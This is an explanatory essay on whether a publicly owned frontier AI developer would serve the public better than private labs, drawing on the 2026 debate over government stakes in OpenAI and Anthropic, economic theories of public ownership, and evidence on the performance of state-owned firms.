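# Would a publicly owned frontier AI developer serve the public better than private labs? Lessons from state enterprises, national champions and public broadcasters

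## What would a publicly owned frontier AI developer be, and who wants one?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models can write software, answer questions about medicine or law, and work through long tasks with little help. The developer gathers enormous amounts of text, code and images and trains a model on them in data centres full of specialised chips. It then adjusts how the model behaves, tests it, and sells access to it. The best-known developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. All three are private labs because private shareholders own them, even where their charters include a public mission.

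A public AI developer is one that a state owns or controls, either directly or through a public body it has set up. This is different from a company that "goes public" by listing its shares on a stock exchange, because its shareholders are still private owners. Governments, senators and some AI companies now argue over whether a public developer would serve the public better than private labs do.

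Until 2026, mostly AI safety researchers and security officials debated public ownership of AI labs. A dispute early that year between the US Department of War and Anthropic over military uses of AI brought the debate to public attention, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to list their shares, at valuations that could reach the $1 trillion range, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Their chief executives had recently been predicting mass job losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cited internal OpenAI documents that project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, while Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion. People who feared losing their jobs to these companies, or having to bail them out, had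 reason to ask who would own the profits.

The US government had also been buying stakes in companies. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private firms. One is the chipmaker Intel, of which the government owns about 10%.

A government can influence a company through laws, taxes and contracts. Ownership also gives it what economists call residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the laws and contracts leave open. They leave a great deal open when a technology changes every few months.

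### What "public" can mean

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) treats subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as the first steps of nationalisation, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That seems too broad a use of the word. Governments subsidise farming in much of the world, but few people would call it nationalised. This section distinguishes four arrangements that differ in who has the final say.

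The simplest form is the state lab, which a government owns outright. Ministers or an agency appoint its managers, the treasury funds it, and its researchers are public employees, much as in a national physics laboratory.

With a public shareholding, the state holds voting shares in a company that private investors also own. Its control depends on the size of the holding and the rights attached to it. With half the votes, the state can block almost any decision. A 5% holding lets it block nothing on its own unless it is a golden share, a small stake that carries a veto over certain decisions. A stake without votes brings the state money but no control, so a company that gives the state only non-voting shares is still a private lab.

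A state can also back a private company with money, purchases or protection from rivals, without taking ownership. This backed champion is not a public developer either, but it belongs in the comparison because it is usually the easiest option to arrange for a government that wants influence without the expense of ownership.

The last arrangement is the chartered corporation. The state founds and funds it, a charter sets out its purpose, and a board runs it without taking orders from ministers on particular decisions. The state lab is also fully public, and on paper the two differ only in who may instruct the director, though in practice that difference may matter more than any other.

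This definition is narrower than the one in the best survey of the subject, Sitaraman and Parek's 2025 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. *The Global Rise of Public AI* counts as public AI any government effort to develop AI infrastructure, from chips and computing centres to models and applications. It excludes regulation and open-source projects without government backing. It identifies four approaches among the programmes it covers, and most of those programmes are far from building a frontier model.

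In outsourced provision, a government contracts with firms such as OpenAI for computing power or access to models. This is quick, but it can entrench the dominant companies and leave officials knowing too little about the technology to bargain well. A backed champion depends largely on arrangements like this. In networked collaboration, the state funds universities and non-profit institutes and lets them mostly run themselves, as New York State does with its Empire AI computing centre. The chartered corporation also operates at arm's length from government. Sitaraman and Parek warn that collaborative networks would need massive scale to compete with private labs for talent.

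Sitaraman and Parek use the term state-corporate fusion for countries such as China and the United Arab Emirates, where the state works through investment funds and companies it partly owns. Public shareholdings and state-backed champions both flourish there, and outsiders find it hard to tell public benefit from private gain. Sitaraman and Parek thought this approach was probably out of reach for governments that did not already control major corporations. That judgement may no longer hold, since thirteen months later an American president was talking about shares in AI companies.

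The remaining approach, the public option, is a service that the state funds and runs alongside private ones. A state lab or a chartered corporation would qualify as long as private labs continued to operate. This approach requires heavy, sustained public spending and a civil service able to run the service.

Publicly owned AI developers are few and young, so most of the evidence about how they might behave comes from older institutions. A state-owned enterprise, the natural counterpart of a state lab, sells goods or services and belongs wholly or mainly to a state. A classic example is Électricité de France, which the French government created when it nationalised gas, electricity and coal between 1944 and 1946. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* describes the industry it replaced as a patchwork of some 200 private generating companies and 1,150 distributors. A national champion is a company,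 often private, that a state favours with money, orders or protection so that it can lead an industry.

The closest parallel to the chartered corporation is a public-service broadcaster such as the BBC, which is publicly funded, legally required to serve the whole public, and formally independent of the government. A state broadcaster is also publicly funded, but the government controls its output. The parallel is close because a widely used AI model, like a broadcaster, informs millions of people about politics, history and the government of the day.

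### Four questions to ask of any developer

Whether a public developer would behave better is too vague a question to answer as it stands, but it breaks down into four narrower ones that also apply to private labs.

An institution is captured when politicians, managers, staff or suppliers steer it away from its public purpose and towards their own ends. Who could do this to a publicly owned AI developer? The concept fits private labs awkwardly, since a company that enriches its shareholders is doing its ordinary job. It fits better where the company has promised to do more than that, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

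Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can find out the facts and impose consequences. A parliamentary committee that can summon an AI developer's director but not see its test results cannot hold the developer fully accountable, and neither can a journalist who obtains the results but has no power to punish anyone.

Efficiency concerns what the public gets for the money, staff and computing power used, and whether another organisation could have produced more with the same resources. Economists worry in particular about the soft budget constraint, the expectation that the state will cover an organisation's losses, which weakens its reason to control costs. A private lab can have a soft budget constraint too, if its investors believe the government would never let it fail.

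Formal independence is the legal protection an institution has from interference, and it often differs from actual independence, the freedom the institution has in practice. An institution is actually independent if the people in charge can refuse a minister and keep their jobs.

Doing well on one question can mean doing worse on another. A minister who can dismiss a director for wasting a billion dollars can also dismiss one because the model gave an unwelcome answer about an election. Removing that power protects directors from political pressure, but it also protects those who waste money.

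### The argument of 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to reporting by the news site NOTUS summarised in Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The public argument began on 1 June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in their own stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, which would pay dividends to everyone.

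Sanders's main premise is that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, code, songs and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the wealth belongs to everyone. He compares AI to oil and points to Norway's fund, worth over $2 trillion, and to Alaska's, which has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades. The comparison supports giving the public a share of the money. It gives less support to his demand that the government have voting shares and equal representation on company boards so that it can block harmful decisions, because Alaskans' dividend doesn't come with a vote on where companies drill. His separate argument for public control is that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of such a technology with almost no democratic input.

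Altman asked to meet Sanders that same week. He told Sanders that he also wanted the public to hold equity but could not support 50%, according to people familiar with the conversation (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*).

On Friday 5 June Trump told reporters that the American people could become partners in the AI revolution and that it "would be a beautiful thing". Hours earlier David Sacks, until recently his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had attacked the Sanders plan. Sacks joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public. His serious objection, he wrote, was that a central government AI could rewrite history, watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sanders and Sacks both fear that a few people will control what everyone else sees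 and decides, but they disagree about whether those people will be company executives or government officials. Sacks's warning applies most to a state lab or a public stake with voting rights, and applies little to a fund that collects dividends and takes no part in running the companies.

Adam Thierer made a broader case on 8 June in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He rejects both outright ownership and small equity stakes because, he says, both assume AI is too important for competitive markets. He argues that markets are how people discover which ideas work, and that officials who co-own AI systems would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He would rather have broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This is a strong objection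 to a state monopoly but a weaker one to a public option, because the private labs would still compete, though against a subsidised rival.

According to Semafor's sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that a 2025 law created, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea.

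Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of his bill on 18 June. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and an independent commission would vote the public's shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimated that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Valuing half of these companies at $7 trillion implies that the whole is worth $14 trillion. That is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic are worth together, so most of the value must be in the AI businesses of the technology giants, which the bill would split from their other operations. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends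 from AI companies "for a very long time", since they spend what they earn. To pay out 5% a year, the fund would then have to sell shares and lose the votes attached to them. Nobody expected the bill to pass a Republican Congress.

At the start of July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed its own version, in which it would give the government 5% of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in its March funding round. That is roughly $125 for each American. Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same share to a common fund modeled on Alaska's. The talks had gone on for more than a year and were still "conceptual", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, and the plan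 might need an act of Congress.

At the time of the offer, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government with a stake would have a vested interest in that decision. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favour. Kalash, who supports small public stakes, also warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may investigate it less aggressively. He would cap or suspend the state's votes and keep the shares away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. Altman said in an interview a week later that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but his remarks, as reported in Smillie's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), did not correct the 5% figure.

 

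By August, some writers on the left were asking what should happen if the companies collapsed. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had argued in July that any public bailout should mean public ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator), develops a version of this idea. It argues that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while rivals' free models lag only a little behind. The labs may therefore be worthless to shareholders but still useful to the public. If investors abandon them, Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the computing side would run like a water or power utility,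 often under local or regional ownership.

Their proposal comes closest of any made in 2026 to a true public developer. They would also bring pay into line with the civil service and let unhappy researchers leave, which is a large risk for an organisation whose value, they say, lies in its scientists and engineers. This would work best if the private labs had failed and researchers had no better-paid jobs to go to.

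Investors were still backing the labs in the autumn. On 19 November Anthropic was about to list its shares in what was expected to be a record debut, and Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026) reported warnings from Senator Elizabeth Warren and others about risks to the global financial system. Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) reported that campaigners called the same day for a tax on the fortunes such sales create. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), from 3 December, focuses on workers and retirement savers who would bear the cost of an AI downturn without owning any AI shares. As far as public reporting shows, no lab had given the government a stake by then, and the Sanders bill had not become law. A stock-market listing also makes a voluntary gift harder, because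 a company that wants to give away 5% of itself has many more owners to persuade.

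## When does theory say public ownership beats private ownership?

A government that wants a service can pay a private company for it or own the organisation that provides it. Economists long compared the two by asking who knows what and who has reason to work hard. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, points out that those questions alone can't explain why ownership should matter. If a government could write a contract that covered every situation in advance, it could get whatever it wanted from a private firm and would gain nothing by owning it. Real contracts have gaps, so ownership is valuable because it comes with residual control rights, the rights to decide what the contract leaves open.

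Contracts for AI leave a lot unspecified because the work changes as it goes along. In a survey in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), every respondent rated the freedom to experiment and revise as at least somewhat important. The standard US federal contract rarely allows this because it starts from a fixed requirement and detailed specifications. A looser contract does, but it leaves more for the supplier to decide.

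### The prison model

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), written with prisons in mind, sets out the best-known theory of when these gaps justify public ownership. In its model, a government agrees on a basic service at a fixed price with one manager, who runs the facility. The manager owns the facility if it is private and is a government employee if it is public.

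Since the contract doesn't cover everything, the manager can later look for two kinds of change. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Hiring fewer guards, for instance, saves money and may lead to more fights. Effort i on improving quality brings a gain of β(i), after subtracting the improvement's running costs. The government can see what the manager does but can't prove it in court, so the two sides can't write an enforceable contract about either kind of effort.

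If we measure effort in money, society's gain over the basic service is

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

This is largest when a little more effort of either kind adds exactly as much as it costs. If c′ is the extra saving from a little more effort, and b′ and β′ are defined in the same way, the ideal is c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps the whole saving, and leaves the government to bear the loss of quality. To earn anything from a better service, the owner must bargain with the government, and in the model the two split the gain equally. The owner therefore maximizes c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, which gives c′ = 1 and β′ = 2. This calculation leaves out the harm b, so the owner cuts costs too much. The owner also puts too little effort into quality, because half the value of any improvement goes to the government.

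A public manager needs the government's permission for any change, so the two bargain over its full effect, including any harm. But the government can also replace the manager, and once colleagues know about an idea, someone else can carry out part of it. Let λ (lambda) be the share of an idea's gains that depends on the person who had it. The manager gets half of that share and therefore maximises (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i, which gives (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1. A public manager takes the harm into account but has only a weak incentive to try anything new, and that incentive weakens as λ falls.

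It follows that costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower.

### A worked example

Suppose that c = 2√e, b = ke and β = 2√i. The square roots mean that savings and improvements get harder as effort increases, and k is the harm that each unit of cost-cutting effort does. These functions keep the arithmetic simple, but nobody has estimated them for a real prison or AI lab. The table shows society's gain over the basic service.

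| Harm k | Share λ | Ideal | Private owner | Public owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.56 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

When k is 0.2, cost-cutting does little harm. The private owner puts one unit of effort into cutting costs, which saves 2 and does harm of 0.2, leaving 0.8 after subtracting the effort's cost of 1. Quality improvements add 0.75, for a total of 1.55. The public manager puts the same effort into quality but only about 0.21 units into cutting costs, and so misses some easy savings.

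When k rises to 0.8, the private owner behaves as before, because someone else bears the harm, and society's gain under private ownership falls to 0.95. The public manager cuts costs even less than before, and society's gain under public ownership is higher, at 1.23.

The last row keeps the harm at 0.8 but lets the government carry out half of any idea without the person who had it. The manager then has so little to gain that new ideas almost stop, and public ownership does worse than private ownership despite the harm from the private owner's cuts. Public ownership does better once those cuts destroy more than about a fifth of what they save if λ is 1, or more than about half if λ is 0.5.

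Hart and colleagues thought prisons were probably a case for public ownership, because the harm from cost cuts is about as large as the savings and there is little room for innovation. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. A Tennessee review counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months at a private prison, against 21 and 51 at two public ones. The reviewers played down the difference because the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

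The company ESMOR ran a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, under a contract that specified the types of workers it had to hire, but it still hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. This is thin evidence, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had collected systematic data.

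In *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo compared 13 publicly and privately run prisons in the Brazilian state of Paraná between 2001 and 2006. The private ones cost less and also did better on order, security and services for inmates. But a warden employed by the state supervised the company's daily operations on site. The warden could take bribes to overlook poor quality. Cabral and colleagues argue that wardens refuse when they expect to keep their jobs for a long time and fear that bad conditions will become public and get them replaced. A supervisor like this gives the state some of the control it would get from owning the prison.

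### An AI lab in place of the prison

Hart and colleagues did not write about AI, so applying their model to a frontier lab extends their work. Cost-cutting effort e would be looking for ways to save money or time on safety testing, such as running shorter tests before a release or hiring fewer outside experts. The saving c(e) would be money, computing power and weeks gained on rivals. The harm b(e) would come from flaws that a longer test would have caught. Effort i would go into better models and better ways of testing them.

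A law or contract can require a lab to test its models. Defining thorough testing for a model nobody has built yet is much harder, so the lab can skimp on testing without breaking any rule.

Much then depends on k. If shorter tests rarely let anything serious through, private ownership looks better because it encourages both savings and invention. If they often do, public ownership looks better. The authors also assume that no cost cut does more harm than it saves, and they call this assumption important. Skipping a test that would have shown that a model helps people make weapons could easily violate it, so the example above may understate the argument for public ownership.

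The value of λ is harder to guess. A few researchers may be the only people who can make their ideas work, which would put λ close to 1. But ideas also spread quickly through a lab's shared code, which would make λ low. The authors also assume that the manager has no other customer for the service, but an AI researcher who dislikes working for the government can join a private lab.

Hart and colleagues say that competition may be the most important thing missing from their model. If customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, a private owner loses customers when quality drops, and so has the right incentives without any government involvement. AI customers can switch between labs, and they can tell whether a model's code runs. They can't easily tell whether the model would help someone plan a cyberattack, and the victims of the attack may not be customers. Hart and colleagues have a similar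 worry about hospitals, since patients often can't tell whether a hospital has saved money on their care. For AI, competition may make this problem worse, because it rewards the lab that releases first.

Private labs must also obey the law, so the alternative to public ownership is regulated private ownership. Hart and colleagues note that regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract, so their model covers it too. The term b(e) then includes only the harm that the rules fail to prevent. Better rules make k smaller and strengthen the case for leaving the lab private. *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998) goes further, arguing that governments can often meet social goals through contracts and regulation without owning anything.

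A good reply to this is that regulators need to know what to look for. The 1997 model assumes the government can see what the manager is doing. In AI, officials may not recognise a shortcut even with the test results in front of them. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) argues that a government gains the expertise to regulate AI by building it, and that nothing else fully replaces that experience. This supports a public developer alongside private labs much more than it supports nationalising all of them, since the government could learn from building one model of its own.

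"The Proper Scope of Government" (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that private companies should develop weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters so much. It argues that the state should keep the armed forces, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could demand a huge payment in an emergency. A general could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general as soon as it becomes suspicious. With a private company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late.

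The case for public ownership of a frontier lab is stronger when the main danger is who controls the model, as with an army, than when the government can write down what the model should do, as it can when it buys weapons from a private maker. A regulator with the legal power to stop a lab on suspicion would have much of the advantage of ownership if it were willing to use that power.

### When politicians have aims of their own

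Hart and colleagues briefly drop the assumption that the government wants what is best for the public. They argue that politicians who take bribes will privatise too much, because a company will pay well to own a prison on good terms, while nobody will pay much for a warden's job that the government could take away. If politicians instead reward supporters with jobs, they will privatise too little, because jobs are easier to hand out in a public organisation.

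*Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) describes a bargain between a politician and a company's manager. The politician wants the company to employ more people than it needs, because those people will vote for the government. The manager wants profits and subsidies. The subsidies come from public money, so a dollar of subsidy costs the politician less than a dollar.

Shleifer and Vishny separate two parts of ownership that usually go together, the right to a company's profits and control over what it does. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and a politician makes it hire unneeded staff who cost 120. If the state owns the company, the treasury bears the whole 120, as 100 in lost profit and 20 in subsidy. If private shareholders own it but the politician still controls hiring through regulation, the shareholders lose 100 and the treasury pays only 20. Because the treasury pays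 less, a heavily regulated private company can end up doing more political favours than a state-owned one.

This matters for AI because politicians can want favours other than jobs. Shleifer and Vishny say their model also works with other political aims, even good ones such as less pollution. A minister might want a lab to build a data centre in a particular region, or to train a model that describes the government kindly. On this theory, private ownership does not by itself prevent political interference, because a government that decides when a lab may release its models, as the White House did with OpenAI, can ask for favours at the shareholders' expense.

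In Shleifer and Vishny's model, if politicians and managers could bribe each other freely and trust each other to keep the bargain, the company would behave the same way whoever owned it. Ownership matters partly because bribery is illegal and no court will enforce a corrupt deal. The model also assumes that politicians find it embarrassing to subsidise rich shareholders. A profitable private company that controls its own decisions then has little to gain from political bargains and can refuse them. A company that loses money, as OpenAI does, lacks this protection.

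### Budgets and bonuses

State subsidies create another problem, the soft budget constraint. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) argues that the more an organisation expects to be rescued, the softer its constraint. Help can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy loans, and it makes an organisation less responsive to prices and less efficient.

A government can end up funding a project that has gone over budget even if it means to be strict. Suppose it expects a training run to cost $10 billion and be worth $12 billion, but after spending the $10 billion it learns that the project needs $6 billion more. At a total of $16 billion, the project should never have started. But the first $10 billion is gone, so spending another $6 billion to get something worth $12 billion now makes sense. A director who expects the government to provide the extra money has little reason to give an honest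 estimate at the start. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare the soft budget constraint with other commitment problems, in which people would like to promise to be strict but can't make the promise believable.

Officials may also keep funding a failing state company because, as Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, the bureaucrats who supervise it would rather hope that it recovers than sell it and admit that they had failed. Governments can rescue private companies too. Shleifer and Vishny mention the carmaker Chrysler, which the US government helped to save.

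A soft budget may have one advantage here, since an organisation that doesn't have to save money has less reason to cut its safety testing. Hart and colleagues make a similar point about state airlines such as Air France, whose large staffs may have made their service better than it was worth.

How an organisation pays its staff can matter as much as who owns it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks. If a school pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

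In a simple case, a worker divides attention between two tasks, giving t₁ to the first and t₂ to the second, and only the total amount of work is tiring. The worker earns a bonus of a₁ for each unit of the first task and a₂ for each unit of the second, and chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂), where C is the burden of the total effort. All the attention goes to the task with the higher bonus. If nobody can measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and any bonus on the first task leaves the second undone. An employer who needs both may do better to pay a fixed wage, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work for it.

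An AI lab can easily measure its revenue, release dates and scores on standard tests of a model's abilities, but it is hard to measure accidents that didn't happen. Shares in the company work like a large bonus for the results that are easy to measure, which gives staff a reason to neglect safety. A fixed public salary removes that reason, though in the 1997 model it also gives people little reward for new ideas. The problem could return if ministers judged a public developer mainly on whether it was catching up with private labs.

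Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. A public or private lab could follow this advice by giving safety testing to separate staff on fixed pay.

### When each side is right

The theory favours a public developer if shortcuts in testing can do serious harm, regulators would miss most of them, researchers will keep having good ideas on a public salary, and politicians leave the developer alone. The theory favours private labs if rules or customers catch most of the shortcuts, much remains to be invented, and investors expect to lose their money when a lab fails.

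Frontier AI may not fit either description, because shortcuts could be dangerous while politicians are also eager to interfere. The choice then depends on which problem is bigger, and we can't determine that from the theoretical models.

A chartered corporation with an independent board is one way to try to address both problems. Shleifer and Vishny's model suggests that if managers really controlled such a company, they would do fewer favours for politicians and get larger subsidies, because politicians who can't give orders have to pay for favours. That could be a good exchange if political control of an AI model is dangerous and the subsidies do no harm beyond their expense.

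Such an arrangement might not last, though. Shleifer and Vishny also argue that politicians always prefer to have control themselves, and that they get less out of owning a company the more independent it is. If a government gave its AI developer real independence, later ministers might prefer to sell it.

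## Are state-owned firms less efficient than private ones?

Economists have compared state-owned firms with private ones since the late 1970s, and most have found that state firms earn lower profits and bring in less revenue per worker. They disagree about how much of the gap comes from ownership itself and how much from the kinds of firms that states end up owning.

The meta-analysis *State Ownership and Political Connections*, by Tihanyi, Aguilera Vaqués and colleagues, pooled the results of 210 studies from 139 countries and found that state ownership had a small negative effect on financial performance. That average could combine a large gap in some countries with none in others. A later study by several of the same researchers, *State ownership, political ideology, and firm performance around the world* (Aguilera, Duran and colleagues, 2020), concluded that the effect depends partly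 on the politics of the government that owns the firms. It drew on 193 studies from 131 countries over 53 years, according to *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance*, an article from Esade, a business school where Aguilera teaches.

### The gap in one large dataset

Sanchez-Navarro (2024), in *What Happens When the State Is Bossing around Markets?*, examined the 2011–2020 accounts of about 2 million firms in 16 European countries for the World Bank. In about 27,000 of them, a national or local government held a stake of at least 10%, directly or through other companies.

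The study compares these firms with private firms in the same country, industry and year, and allows for differences in size, age and whether a firm's shares trade on a stock exchange. In simplified form, the equation is

performance = α + β × S + controls + error

where S is 1 if the state owns at least 10% of the firm and 0 if it doesn't. The number β is the average gap between state firms and similar private ones.

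State firms brought in about 32% less revenue per worker than private firms (β was −0.386 on a log scale, and e^(−0.386) ≈ 0.68). Their profit margins (profit before tax as a share of revenue) were 6.3 percentage points lower, and their return on assets (net income as a share of everything the firm owns) was 5 percentage points lower.

These averages probably exaggerate the difference between typical firms. In 13 of the 16 countries, the median state firm's profit margin was less than 3.5 percentage points below the median private firm's, and in Portugal and Lithuania it was slightly higher. The medians don't adjust for firm size or industry, but they suggest that a minority of state firms with heavy losses accounts for much of the average gap.

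The dataset leaves out Germany, France, Britain and Scandinavia, and about half of its state firms were Russian. Russia's state may be an unusually bad owner. Iwasaki, Mizobata and Muravyev pooled 877 estimates from 29 studies of Russian firms and found that government ownership hurt the firms at every level of government. In every country in the dataset, the median state firm had fewer than 100 employees, so many of these firms were probably local companies, very different from national champions.

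The gap also appears outside Russia. *State-Owned Enterprises in Europe* (Merlevede and Muylle, 2025), which uses a dataset its authors built at Ghent University for 2002 to 2018, finds that state firms did worse than private ones on a range of measures.

### Comparing each state firm with a private twin

Sanchez-Navarro does not claim that ownership caused the gap. Each firm has the same ownership category in the data for the whole decade, so the study can't track firms as they move between state and private ownership.

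Lazzarini and Musacchio (2014), in *State Ownership and Firm-level Performance*, tried to get closer to the causal effect of state ownership. They studied 482 large listed companies with state shareholders between 1997 and 2012. The state controlled 199 and held a minority stake in the other 283. They matched each of the 482 to the most similar private company from a group of 422, based on industry, year, size, debt, reliance on buildings and equipment, and how rich and well governed the country was. Only 15.6% of the majority-owned state firms had a private counterpart in the same country and industry, so the match often came from abroad.

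Compared in this way, state firms looked only slightly worse. Their return on assets was 0.9 points lower under minority state ownership and 1.3 points lower under majority ownership, and the second difference could have been due to chance. Majority-owned firms did worse on operating profit and productivity, but they had higher market values relative to their assets than the matched private firms. Lazzarini and Musacchio called these results mixed support for the idea that state firms underperform.

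They then looked at how firms changed when something went wrong. Suppose a state firm has always earned less than its twin because it has to serve remote villages. The villages are there both before and after a recession, so comparing changes in profit removes their effect:

effect = (state firm after − state firm before) − (twin after − twin before)

Lazzarini and Musacchio found that after recessions, return on assets fell 4.1 percentage points more at majority state-owned firms than at similar private firms. They defined a recession as two years of economic growth followed by two years of decline. Around elections, the state firms also declined relative to the private firms on most measures, though not on return on assets. In advanced economies alone, the election effect disappeared but the recession effect remained.

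Their explanation is that governments stop the firms they control from closing plants or laying people off in a recession, and press them to hold prices down before an election. That makes the firms less profitable but may benefit the public. Sanchez-Navarro found that state firms were better at preserving jobs when the pandemic struck in 2020, and Merlevede and Muylle found that state firms had steadier employment and gave their suppliers steadier orders. When a private firm lays people off, its accounts improve while the treasury pays their unemployment benefits, an expense that none of these comparisons counts against the firm.

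### Weak firms, chosen firms and low prices

Even a careful comparison can mislead if private firms disappear when they fail and state firms don't. For example, a group of five private firms and a group of five state firms might both have returns of −10%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, an average of 2%. If the loss-making private firm closes and the loss-making state firm stays open, the private average rises to 5% while the state average stays at 2%, a 3-point gap that isn't caused by bad management of the state firms.

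State firms do go out of business less often than private ones and hold up better in crises, according to *State-Owned Enterprises across Europe* by De Lange and Merlevede, which covered 27 countries from 2002 to 2012. This biases the comparison if the question is whether state managers are worse at their jobs. For a taxpayer, though, it is one of the real costs of state ownership, because the soft budget constraint keeps failing firms open with money that could have gone elsewhere.

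*The Financial Premium and Real Cost of Bureaucrats in Businesses* (2024), another World Bank paper, estimates that cost using data from 24 European countries from 2010 to 2016. It finds that firms with the state as a direct shareholder raise money more cheaply than private ones. A simulation then removes every such firm and gives its funding to private companies. Productivity across the economy falls, by as much as 40% in the worst case, because some state firms use their resources better than the private firms that would replace them. Closing only the poor performers raises productivity in every country, by up to 15%. Both figures are the upper ends of a model's ranges, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Together, though, the results suggest that poorly performing state firms cause much of the damage and that governments are slow to close them.

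Sanchez-Navarro also sees signs of soft budgets in how state firms borrow, but the evidence is mixed. For every dollar due within a year, state firms held 35 cents less in cash and other short-term assets than private firms, which is consistent with soft budgets. However, the share of assets funded by shareholders was about 5.5 percentage points higher in state firms. Sanchez-Navarro interprets this as a sign of heavier debt, but it means their debt was lighter. Lazzarini and Musacchio also found that majority-owned state firms carried less debt than private ones.

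Governments also choose which firms to sell. If they sell the healthy ones because buyers want them, privatised firms will look better than state-owned ones whatever the new owners do. Something like this may have happened in the Czech Republic, which privatised a large part of its industry in the 1990s. *Are some owners better than others in Czech privatized firms?* (Iwasaki and Kočenda, 2017) pooled 1,171 estimates from 34 studies. Firms with foreign owners did very well, but those with domestic private owners did no better than state-owned ones, so private ownership by itself wasn't enough to improve performance. Foreign investors may have brought skills and money that Czech owners lacked, or they may have picked the best firms.

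Lazzarini and Musacchio checked for this kind of selection among their listed companies. Past performance mostly didn't predict which firms had state shareholders, so these governments hadn't simply taken on failing firms. But profitability fell most in recessions, relative to the private firms they were matched with, at the firms that most resembled a typical majority state-owned firm: large, with a lot of expensive equipment, and based in a poorer country. One explanation is that governments had kept the firms they most wanted to steer.

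Low prices can also make a state firm look less productive than it is. Suppose two water companies each have 100 workers who supply a million cubic metres a year. The private one charges $10 a cubic metre and the state one charges $7. The workers do the same job, but revenue per worker is $100,000 in the private company and $70,000 in the state one. By Sanchez-Navarro's measure the state company is 30% less productive, although its customers have saved $3 million. If even a modest part of the 32% gap comes from prices like these, the gap is a poor guide to how well people work. Lower prices would explain less of the results in competitive industries, where a state firm can't charge much more or less than the market price without losing customers or money.

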